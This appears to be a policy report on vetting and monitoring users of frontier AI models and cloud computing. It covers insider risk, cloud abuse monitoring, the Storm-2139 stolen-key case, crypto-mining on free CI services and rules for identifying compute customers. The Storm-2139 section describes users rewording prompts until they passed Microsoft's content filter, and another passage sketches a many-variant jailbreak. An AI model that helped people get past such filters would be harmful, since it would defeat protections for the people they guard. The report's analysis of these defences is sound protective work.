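A virologist's knowledge and intentions don't change on the last day of work, but supervision ends. No biosafety committee reviews the next experiment, and colleagues are unlikely to notice something strange. That is a fair reason to end access to the most dangerous material, but a poor reason to stop the virologist from finishing the analysis for a paper.

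Closing a departing scientist's account on time depends on the university. OpenAI's preview form asked for timely removal of access, but OpenAI may not know that someone has left until the university acts. If the university checks its list every six months, the scientist could keep the login for almost that long. A new job doesn't necessarily restore access, because the new employer needs its own approval. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a similar rule for research credits, which scientists can't take to another university.

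The self-taught biologist has the most difficulty with these schemes. Registering a company wouldn't solve the problem, because OpenAI's terms for its general models call for controls such as dividing sensitive duties among employees, which a one-person company can't do. The biologist could use the general models with their usual safeguards, but these may block the questions that the test depends on.

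Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people without an institution to use the most powerful design tools alone. They argue that a design is useless until somebody makes and tests it, which requires a laboratory. But that requirement would also hinder an attacker without a laboratory, which makes excluding amateurs less urgent. Feldman and colleagues reply that people could still collect dangerous knowledge, share designs or have them made abroad. This is a good argument for strict rules on tools that can design whole genomes, but it doesn't justify the same rules for a diagnostic test. Carter and Butchello's levels handle this difference better.

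Some scientists who qualify may still not apply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said researchers might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

### Insiders with good credentials

An insider can pass every check honestly because their passport, university and declared project are all real. The misuse may consist of a few extra questions that fit the project.

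Monitoring can help find approved biologists who intend harm, but they are probably very rare. If two of 10,000 approved biologists intend harm, and monitoring flags one of them and 1% of the others, reviewers have to clear about 100 honest scientists to find that one. Reviewers would compare each person's requests with their declared project, and the harmful user's requests might match very well.

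The provider and the employer also have different information. The provider can see that a vaccine researcher has begun asking how a virus survives in the air, while the employer may know that the vaccine project ended in March. Neither fact is alarming alone, so a reviewer needs a contact at the institution who knows the work. The named person in OpenAI's terms could be that contact, unless that person is the insider.

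OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, whose users have passed a further review and have access to a more capable model. That makes sense if the review removes most of the risk, but less so for insiders, because a review of the organisation is least likely to catch them and they can do more damage with the more capable model.

A firm limit on content is the best protection, because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's character. *BioTIER* closes its most dangerous set of content to ordinary verified researchers, and requires extra vetting even for biosecurity specialists who need it to test a model's safeguards. An insider could still misuse the material that verified biologists need for their work, but would not receive the most dangerous instructions just for having a university post. The few honest scientists who need those instructions would have to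 get them from colleagues or the literature, as they did before.

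## Abuse monitoring when a cloud company hosts the model

Many businesses use frontier models through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, where they already rent computing power and storage. The cloud company and the model's developer hold different evidence about the same user. The cloud company signs the contract, sends the bill and may have known the customer for years. The developer knows best what its model can do and how people attack it, but may never learn the customer's name or see any of its requests.

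### Who sees the requests

Which company handles a customer's requests depends on the model as well as the cloud. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment and doesn't make customers' requests or the models' answers available to OpenAI. For Claude on Azure, Anthropic runs the model and processes the requests, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. If a bank employee put half of a suspicious question to GPT and the other half to Claude, both through Azure, neither Microsoft nor Anthropic would have the whole question.

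AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs its own monitoring on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it doesn't share retained requests and answers with outside developers. In 2024 AWS didn't store requests or answers at all, and it gave developers at most anonymised statistics from its classifiers. A developer might learn from such statistics that harmful-looking requests had doubled in a week, but not which new jailbreak people were using.

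The cloud company may not know who the end users are either. When a software company serves its own users through one Azure account, Microsoft assesses their combined traffic for abuse. Microsoft has offered a separate report that identifies potentially abusive end users, but like OpenAI's suspensions of individual users, it depends on identifiers that the software company supplies.

### What each cloud checks and keeps

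The three companies' rules in late 2026 differ most in what they store:

| | OpenAI's models on Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Other developers' advanced models on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening | Requests, answers and patterns of use | Depends on the model | All requests and answers |
| Storage | Material for human review, with no period stated | Up to 30 days: flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Everything, for up to 30 days |
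| Human review | Microsoft staff, if automated review is unsure | AWS staff, for flagged Fable traffic | Google staff, for flagged requests |
| Requests passed to the developer | None | None | Unclear for Fable 5 |
| Reduced monitoring | Approved customers only | Zero data retention for eligible customers | Zero data retention if the developer approves |

Microsoft describes its process in the most detail. Classifiers first rate how harmful each request and answer is. A second system scores the customer's pattern of use, giving more weight to frequent or severe content and to signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged material, and a Microsoft employee may look at it if the model's confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. Customers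 may not get that chance if the abuse is severe or recurring.

A legitimate counselling service could score badly on this system because its users often describe self-harm. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms on Bedrock can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business need, and gives the examples of police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes about people in crisis. For these customers, the chance to explain matters more than the accuracy of the first classifier. They also need to answer AWS's emailed questions, because AWS may suspend customers that don't.

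Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes three levels of monitoring. For most of its own models, Google may store suspicious requests for up to 90 days. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version for security work, it may log all requests and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, rather than Google's standard online terms, are exempt by default from request logging at the first of these two levels and from human review at both.

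The third level covers Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. For these models, a Cloud Master Agreement isn't enough to avoid logging, and the developer has to approve any exemption. The developer therefore helps decide which customers to trust, even though Google has the closer relationship with them.

None of the three companies appears to have published how many customers its monitoring has flagged or suspended on these services, or how many suspensions were mistaken. Amazon says Bedrock rejects and reports known images of child sexual abuse, but matching known images is much easier than judging a customer's purpose. Microsoft could give some idea of how often its monitoring is wrong by publishing how many customers it emailed, how many gave an explanation it accepted, and how many it suspended and later restored.

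### The dispute over Anthropic's access to the records

Cloud customers objected strongly when Anthropic asked for more information about how they used its models. From the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied on every cloud that offered the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreaking method that sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that one works, which a provider can recognise only by looking at the requests together.

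To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS send their requests and answers to Anthropic, where staff might review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that this data had stayed inside AWS for all earlier models, and that many companies' legal and security reviewers had approved Bedrock because of that guarantee. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, said that without the guarantee Bedrock was just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". One customer with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a company may share patients' records. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

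The sharing rule on Bedrock ended with Fable 5.1, for which AWS kept the records and did the safety review itself. The arrangement on Google Cloud is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data there, or Google's instruction may be an outdated one from June. A hospital would need to know which explanation is right before sending patient records.

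Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, explains how monitoring will work for eligible customers that keep the records themselves. Automated systems will look for serious misuse and stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to read the text.

This should work well when an outsider has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer can check whether its own engineers sent the requests. It would work badly if the customer were misusing the model, because the people under suspicion would receive the flag and be warned. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to these customers, but the arrangement depends heavily on choosing honest organisations.

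Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. AWS offers this until the end of 2026. Anthropic accepts some risk by allowing this, since it says stolen enterprise credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Limiting the offer to reputable companies does little to reduce that risk because thieves can steal their credentials too.

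### Microsoft's exemption for approved customers

Microsoft has a longer-standing way of trusting some customers more than others. Approved customers can have "modified abuse monitoring", under which Microsoft neither stores their requests and answers for abuse monitoring nor lets its staff review them. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in the Storm-2139 case described the exemption as meant for sensitive or regulated data where harmful output or misuse was unlikely. A law firm that summarises confidential contracts would be a good example.

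Microsoft's current description of the exemption doesn't mention low risk, but the company says that only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, and that some advanced models have stricter criteria. An account manager may know what a customer's product does, which is better evidence of legitimate use than a passport check, but also has a commercial reason to keep a customer that spends millions. The rule probably favours large companies, since a start-up with equally confidential data and heavy use can't apply if it has no account team and isn't in an eligible programme.

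Under the exemption, automated review can still check requests as they arrive, but Microsoft does not store the text or have people check the software's judgments. Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate. Less accurate detection can mean more wrong flags as well as more missed abuse. A wrongly flagged law firm would face the same difficulty as the security tester under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, because clearing its name could mean disclosing its clients' secrets.

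If automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review to reduce the risk of future restrictions. Human review is a sensible middle step between full trust and suspension, although a firm with a legal duty of confidentiality may be unable to accept it.

The monitoring exemption doesn't change how many requests a customer may send, and Anthropic's new safeguards also leave usage limits unchanged. Cloud companies don't appear to offer higher limits in return for closer monitoring. Such an offer might suit a university group that wants to run a large public benchmark and has little need to keep its requests private.

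### Storm-2139

Microsoft's monitoring exposed its best-documented case of misuse in late July 2024, when the company found prohibited content that someone had generated with customers' API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to prove it has permission. Microsoft concluded that thieves had stolen the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

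The group behind the thefts, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had three kinds of members. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and sold access, and users made images with it. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes many of these as sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The providers' service sent each user's request through a relay to the Azure OpenAI Service with a stolen key attached, so the request appeared to Microsoft's systems to come from the company that owned the key.

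Microsoft says the group collected keys that customers had exposed publicly. Developers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, and thieves run programs that search for these keys. However, Microsoft told the court it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of the keys.

The group's software also told users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which helped them find wording that got through. According to the complaint, the defendants generated thousands of harmful images.

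On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website the group relied on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft also got permission to start gathering evidence early and redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators.

After the court filings became public in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently wrote to the lawyers to inform on fellow members, and one message described a relay with more than 3,500 users. The sender had reason to exaggerate someone else's operation, so that number is weak evidence of the group's size.

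On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer members of the group to US and foreign law enforcement. No final judgment in the civil case appears to have been reported.

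The amended complaint lists seven users, identified only by aliases or places of residence. Microsoft accused four of making harmful images, but the other three didn't appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. Monitoring only for harmful content would probably have missed them. Microsoft described these three as newly discovered, so it seems to have found them by investigating the network that served them.

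No single cloud company could see all of the group's activity. Microsoft alleged that one defendant's relay used what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that two other defendants had relays for several companies' AI services. The group also saved images on a server it rented from AWS. Google could see requests under its own customers' names, and AWS could see an ordinary rented server, but neither would necessarily have known about the stolen Azure keys.

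### When the customer is real and the requests are someone else's

Identity checks, however strict, could not have exposed the misuse of these keys, because the companies that owned them were real Microsoft customers. A thief also gets any exemptions Microsoft has granted the customer. If one of the keys had belonged to a customer with modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft would have had no stored requests to investigate. Microsoft also lets some approved customers turn off its content filters, and a key to such a service would be especially valuable to someone who wanted images the filters block.

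A sudden change in the customer's behaviour is better evidence of misuse. Suppose an insurer sends 4,000 requests each working day to summarise claims, and Microsoft's classifiers flag four of them because they describe injuries. A thief then uses the insurer's key to make 400 image requests overnight, 60 of which are flagged. Total volume rises by only 10%, which could be a busy day. But daily flags rise from four to 64, and the key has never been used for images or at night before.

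The same theft is much harder to notice in a heavy user's traffic. A company 100 times the size of the insurer, with 400,000 requests and 400 flags a day, would see its daily flags rise by 15%, to 460. If the company runs 100 separate applications, each with its own key and record, the thief's requests stand out in the record of the application whose key was stolen. Microsoft stores material for human review separately for each of a customer's resources, so a company that divides its work this way may also be easier to protect.

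Honest customers change their behaviour too. The insurer might launch a late-night chat service for people who have just had accidents, and would then send more requests, at new hours, with more descriptions of injuries. If the cloud company automatically suspended the insurer over these changes, it would cut off those people on the day the service opened.

The cloud company can ask the insurer whether the new requests are its own. A customer whose key has been stolen wants the thief stopped as much as the cloud company does, whereas asking a suspected distiller would only warn it. The thief is also unlikely to see the question, because an API key alone doesn't give access to the customer's email.

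If the insurer doesn't recognise the requests, replacing the stolen key shuts out the thief and lets the insurer keep using the model once it has updated its software. Suspending the whole account would punish the victim. Under Microsoft's rules, though, a customer may lose the chance to explain if the abuse is severe, and a thief could easily reach that threshold by making illegal images. Microsoft doesn't appear to have said publicly whether any of Storm-2139's victims lost access, or who paid for the images made with their keys.

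Watching for changes in a customer's behaviour would still miss a careful thief. Someone who used the insurer's key for 40 harmless requests a day, during office hours, would add 1% to its traffic and would probably raise no flags. The three users whom Microsoft accused of unlawful access but not of making forbidden content may have looked much like this. A new customer has no past behaviour for comparison, so a thief who steals its key in the first week may look like a customer trying out the service.

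## Crypto-mining on free cloud computing

Cloud companies dealt with stolen accounts and fake customers long before they hosted frontier models. Many of the people behind these accounts wanted processor time to mine cryptocurrency. A mining program makes huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the currency's network pays new coins to whoever finds an answer. Most miners join a pool, a server that hands out parts of the work and divides the payment.

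### Why mining pays on someone else's computer

Mining cryptocurrency on rented computers usually loses money, but a miner who never pays the bill keeps everything the mining earns. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, a report for the security company Sysdig, estimated that earning $137 would take about $103,000 of computing at GitHub's prices.

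Many free cloud plans offered continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests a program on a temporary computer each time a developer changes the code. A CI service runs whatever code the customer sends, so a miner can pass off mining as a test. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, gave each free account 2,000 minutes a month, which Morin valued at $15. At the same rate of return, a miner would earn two cents from those minutes and so would need thousands of accounts.

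LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI* describes a user who mined on four CI services at once and made $77 a month at the peak price of the currency they mined. The total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, which made even small operations worthwhile. In May 2021, The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* listed ten services that miners had abused.

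High processor use alone doesn't identify crypto-miners, because a protein-folding simulation can also keep every processor busy for days. Cirrus Labs' *Limiting free usage of Cirrus CI* (2023) reports that paid jobs on the company's CI service used 80% of their processor capacity on average, compared with 30–40% for free jobs, so a rule against heavy use would have affected paying customers first.

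Miners can also slow their programs down. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran slowed-down mining programs alongside ordinary web servers and databases. The mining programs used about as much of the processor as the other programs did, or less.

### Automated Libra

*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a report by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a South African group that they call Automated Libra. In a campaign called PurpleUrchin, the group created more than 130,000 accounts on services including GitHub, Togglebox and Heroku. Of these, 100,723 were on Heroku, which runs customers' web applications.

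The group's software filled in the sign-up forms and fetched the confirmation codes from an email account. GitHub also asked new users which of several pictures showed a spiral galaxy. The software inverted each picture's colours, measured how skewed its red values were, and chose the picture with the lowest skew. At its peak in November 2022, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. The group also connected through servers around the world, which made the accounts harder to link.

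Some of the accounts ran up bills and never paid them. Unit 42 found that one of the largest unpaid balances was $190, but suspected that others could have been much larger. It concluded that the group had used fake or stolen payment cards.

Sysdig discovered the crypto-mining operation after its scanner flagged suspicious behaviour in a software package on Docker Hub, a public library of such packages. Its researchers linked the package to more than 130 others and about 2,900 accounts. Unit 42 later analysed over 250 gigabytes of data from the operation and found more than 40 times as many accounts. The group had kept creating accounts in the meantime, but the gap still shows that a base rate can be far too low when it counts only the abusers someone has caught.

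### What the free services changed

Microsoft, which offers free CI through Azure Pipelines, was among the first companies to restrict such a service. *Change in Azure Pipelines Grant for Public Projects* (Machiraju, 2021) reported that miners and other abusers were behind a high percentage of new public projects. In February 2021 Microsoft stopped automatically giving new public projects free capacity. *Change in Azure Pipelines Grant for Private Projects* (Machiraju, 2021) reported that this stopped the abuse of public projects, but that the miners moved to private ones.

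Microsoft then made many new customers apply for free capacity and promised an answer in two to three business days. A student commented that they had waited a week without a reply and could not practise. Machiraju told commenters that Microsoft ignored requests it suspected were not genuine, so an honest applicant it wrongly suspected would have heard nothing.

From May 2021, GitLab required new free users to provide a payment card, which it didn't charge, before they could run jobs on its computers (GitLab, 2021). People without a card could still run jobs on their own machines. GitLab called the check "imperfect" but expected each extra barrier to make abuse more expensive. JFrog, another software company, introduced a similar rule that August and said that only a small minority of users had caused the problem.

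GitHub kept CI free for public projects, but miners were putting mining code in changes they proposed to other people's projects. The project's CI ran the code automatically, and GitHub could then penalise the project's owners. In April 2021, GitHub (2021) announced that someone from the project would have to approve a first-time contributor's jobs, and that it would penalise the account that proposed the change rather than the project's owners. In July 2026, it also began to hold jobs for approval when it suspects them of stealing login credentials (GitHub, 2026).

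The 2021 change may not have fully protected project owners. In *GitHub Banned All CI for Our (OSS) Org*, BlueMatt complained in June 2026 that GitHub had disabled CI for an entire open-source organisation for weeks. GitHub representatives told the organisation that the cause appeared to be outside contributors whom GitHub had flagged for mining. This is only BlueMatt's account, but it describes the error GitHub had set out to prevent.

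Other services ended free computing altogether. Docker closed about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of April 2021, found another 2,200 miners the following week, and withdrew free automatic builds in June (Docker, 2021). Heroku ended its free plan in November 2022, after which its cheapest plan for running an application cost $7 a month. It blamed "fraud and abuse" without mentioning mining, and promised a programme for students and non-profits. The free plan had supported teachers and students for many years, according to RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022).

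When SourceHut, a small code-hosting company, introduced a fee for its build service, its founder, DeVault (2021), expected in *Cryptocurrency is an abject disaster* that about half the service's users would be affected. But SourceHut's *builds.sr.ht migration* offered free service to anyone who emailed to say they couldn't afford the fee, "no questions asked". This meant much more work for a miner with dozens of accounts, who would have had to write a believable email for each, than for an honest student, who had to write only one.

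None of these companies appears to have published how much mining fell or how many honest users left. But leaving the free plans unchanged would have hurt honest users too. Microsoft confirmed that abuse had caused long waits for paying customers. DeVault (2025) recalled in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* that SourceHut had near-complete outages whenever miners got around its defences.

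Cirrus Labs limited free use later than most providers. It first tried traffic analysis and machine learning, which compared customers' configuration files and processor use. In September 2023, it capped free use at about 16,000 processor-minutes a month. Cirrus Labs said the cap wouldn't affect most users and would let it remove some abuse checks that slowed everyone's jobs.

### How detectors recognise a miner

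A detector can search a machine's memory for pieces of known mining programs, or watch for connections to known mining pools and for Stratum, the protocol many miners use to receive work. It can also flag a new account that uses its full quota at once, although a student with a deadline may do the same.

Miners can get around all of these checks. Automated Libra used less common mining software and sent its traffic through its own relay, which hid the pools. LayerCI described another miner who ran the mining code inside a web page and had an automated browser keep the page open for almost an hour. CI customers often automate browsers to test their websites, so this looked like normal work.

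A detector can also test a suspected mining pool directly. *CryptoCatch* (2026) describes a system that contacts the server and greets it as a mining program would. A server that replies like a pool is very probably one, and a private relay might be detectable in the same way. The paper reports that this step cut false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%. These figures are probably the share of flags that were wrong, because a detector that flagged 30% of legitimate connections would be useless.

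Park and colleagues look instead at the requests a program makes to the operating system. Some miners keep their processor use low by repeatedly requesting that the system run other programs first, but those requests are themselves detectable. The detector first examines the requests from a whole machine and then, if they look suspicious, those from each program. In tests with 123 real mining programs, the two stages achieved F1 scores of 96% and 92%. An F1 score combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of miners caught, so it would be lower on a cloud where miners are rarer than in the test.

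In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) tested common detection methods on other kinds of attack because they knew of no public dataset of mining in real clouds. One dataset, of traffic between smart devices, had 104,381 normal events and 3,005 attacks in its test portion. Five of the six methods caught about 97% of the attacks and wrongly flagged only 3.8% of the normal events, but 57% of their flags were false alarms. If only one event in 1,000 had been an attack, more than 97% of the flags would have been false alarms. The sixth method raised only 17 false alarms but missed 28% of the attacks.

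The study also shows that a test can greatly overstate a detector's accuracy. When Chakravorty and Elsayed left timestamps in the data, one method was 99.996% accurate, because the attacks had happened in consecutive blocks and the method could learn when they occurred. On a second dataset, accuracy fell from above 99.5% to 77–80% when the test included new types of attack. No cloud company appears to have published error rates for its own mining detector.

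### Limits that rise with an account's record

With graduated limits, a new account starts with little capacity and earns more by paying its bills and causing no trouble. GitLab's *Compute minutes* describes a simple version, in which free accounts get 400 minutes a month and paying accounts get more. In January 2022, GitLab also dropped the card check for jobs on accounts that still had purchased minutes left.

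Suppose a cloud company lets each customer owe $10 or the total of its past payments, whichever is greater. A miner who disappears immediately gets $10 of computing, which earns about 1.3 cents at Sysdig's estimated rate. Building up a good payment record first would lose money, because the miner would have to pay $1,000 before disappearing with a $1,000 debt, and the unpaid computing would earn only $1.33.

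The limit doesn't stop someone from opening accounts in bulk. If Automated Libra had taken $10 of computing from each of 130,000 accounts, the providers would have lost $1.3 million and the group would have earned about $1,700. That is about 1.3 cents per account, so a sign-up check that cost the group two cents per account would have wiped out its profit. A check that miners can pass may therefore still deter them, as GitLab hoped.

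Payment is weaker evidence of legitimate use when the price is fixed. A CodeShip engineer told The Record that miners sometimes paid the small fees for the company's CI accounts, which cost much less than renting the same computing directly, and then mined at maximum capacity.

Graduated limits are hardest on honest newcomers with large jobs. A doctoral student who needs $2,000 of computing this week has no track record. Paying in advance would remove the provider's risk, but only if the student has the money. A sponsor can help, though miners exploit sponsors too. Clark (2023), in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, describes miners who used online courses to get free access to Google's platform for building AI models, much as fraudsters exploited Anthropic's education programme.

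### Mining and model copying compared

Both miners and model copiers spread their use across many accounts so that each looks like a small user, and both switch to another route when a provider closes one. CI companies responded to the miners by setting up informal working groups. According to DeVault, the companies used these groups to share defences and warn one another when miners used one platform against another. Model providers could set up similar groups to deal with copiers.

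A provider can confirm mining much more easily than model copying. A miner has to run a recognisable kind of program and send the results somewhere. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and DigitalOcean all ban mining without approval (SiliconANGLE, 2022), so a reviewer who finds the program doesn't have to work out why the customer is running it. Someone who copies a model trains the copy on their own computers, and the provider sees only questions that an honest customer might also ask.

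Graduated limits also work less well against copiers because the answers can be worth more to a copier than they cost. At five cents each, the 28.8 million exchanges in the alleged Alibaba campaign would have cost $1.44 million, which a large technology company could easily afford. A copier who pays on time and causes no trouble would earn higher limits and could then copy faster. Late detection also does more harm with copiers, because closing a miner's account ends the income from it, but a copier keeps every answer collected before the ban.

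SourceHut has had trouble with both cryptocurrency miners and web crawlers. It could charge the miners because they needed its build computers. By 2025 its main problem was crawlers that collected training data for language models from its public pages. SourceHut's founder, Drew DeVault, wrote that they came from tens of thousands of network addresses, each making no more than one request in any period SourceHut measured. The crawlers were so hard to tell apart from ordinary visitors that SourceHut's defences sometimes affected real users too.

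## Customer-identity rules for cloud computing and the lesson from banks

Crypto-miners left unpaid bills, which gave cloud companies a reason to check their customers. The companies have no such reason to check a customer who pays in full, even one who is training a dangerous model or working for a hostile army. Proposals to require these checks anyway draw on banking, where know-your-customer checks have been compulsory for decades.

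### The GovAI proposal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify anyone who buys enough computing to train a frontier model. They suggested an initial threshold of about the total number of arithmetic operations used to train GPT-4. Only a handful of models had needed that much computing in 2023, and training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million.

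A cloud company charges for each chip by the hour, so it can work out from its bills the maximum number of operations a customer could have run. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to outside estimates for GPT-4, and a customer rents 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the customer would reach the threshold after about 23 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%, which would come after about 12 and 19 days. If the customer hadn't passed the checks by day 23, the company would cut off access.

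The customer would supply its registration papers, the names of its directors, and identity details for its beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. It would also describe in general terms how it planned to use the computing. The cloud company would check these details against official registries and watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

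It would then report "high-risk" customers to the government. Signs of high risk include being on a US sanctions list, having unclear funding, and having a senior manager who currently works at a research institution in a country of concern. Another sign is a request for much more computing than the leading models normally need, which would flag any company that pulled ahead of its rivals. Egan and Heim accept this because they want the government to know who is working at the frontier, whether or not those developers have done anything wrong.

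They also wanted to close a gap in export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced US chips could still rent them through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

The cloud company wouldn't look at the customer's code or data, so it often couldn't tell whether the customer was training a new model or running an existing one. The scheme would also miss small specialised models, including some that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. But Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it, so few honest customers would face checks by accident. This is a clear advantage over checks on users of a frontier model, where no such gap separates ordinary customers from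 those worth checking.

### The 2024 proposed rule

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule. It would require US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Commerce could also restrict or bar customers from particular countries.

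The identity checks would have no minimum purchase and would cover even free trials. Providers would have to determine which customers were foreign and collect those customers' names, addresses, payment details and network addresses. They would also have to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*. Providers would have a year to prepare once the rule became final, and violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

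The training reports covered foreign customers' large models that someone could use in cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that this might include every sufficiently large model, since Commerce would set the technical limits later. The executive order behind the reports set a provisional limit of 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in the example above.

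The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if it ran a good programme to detect and prevent abuse of its service. In effect, a provider could choose to monitor how customers used its service instead of verifying their identities.

Cloud companies and trade groups objected that attackers would pass the checks by using stolen identities or other people's accounts. The Storm-2139 case supports this objection, because the stolen keys belonged to genuine Microsoft customers. Another objection was that honest foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States that wouldn't check their identity. That seems more likely for small customers, who can move easily, than for a company that needs 10,000 advanced chips. Critics also worried about the cost to small providers and about conflicts with foreign privacy laws.

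Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by late 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the order behind the training reports in January 2025. However, a 2026 White House notice extending the national emergency over cyberattacks still cites the order behind the identity checks, which he signed in 2021. Commerce could still finish the identity-check half of the rule.

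### Licences for remote computing

The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is about who owns the customer. From 2009 until then, Commerce had treated renting out computing power as outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Commerce decides applications case by case.

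"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has about 989 × 16, or 15,800, units, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. At full speed they would take about ten months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example, so the rule covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind.

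Data centres and chip exporters have to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An ordinary identity check would pass a Singapore company with a real office, a good payment record and a local director with a valid passport, even if its parent is in Shanghai. The supplier could not easily plead ignorance, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable and can be inferred from deliberate avoidance of the facts.

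Ownership is a matter of record, so a supplier can often establish it without judging anyone's intentions. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, is harder to apply. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 chips to rank products during the day and use them to train a language model at night, and its bill might look the same as if it had only ranked products.

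Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also applies across "linked" data centres, which share work as one system. This makes it harder to split a large order among one company's data centres. But a customer who rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers might stay below the limit at each one. Those chips would be poorly connected for training one large model, though they could still run many smaller jobs.

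Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

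The Commerce Department had already begun to rely on chip buyers' own checks. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that exporters who want to sell these chips must describe how the buyer screens remote users.

| | GovAI proposal | 2024 proposed rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom providers check | Buyers of frontier-scale computing | All foreign customers | Customers who may have Chinese or other embargoed owners |
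| What triggers action | Total operations | An account, or a large training run | Computing capacity above the limit |
| What follows | Report if high-risk | Identity record, report on training | Licence application |
| Status in late 2026 | Proposal | Not final | In force |

### What checks have achieved in banking

US banks must identify their customers, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce the first reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks met them. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston caused a sharp rise in reports.

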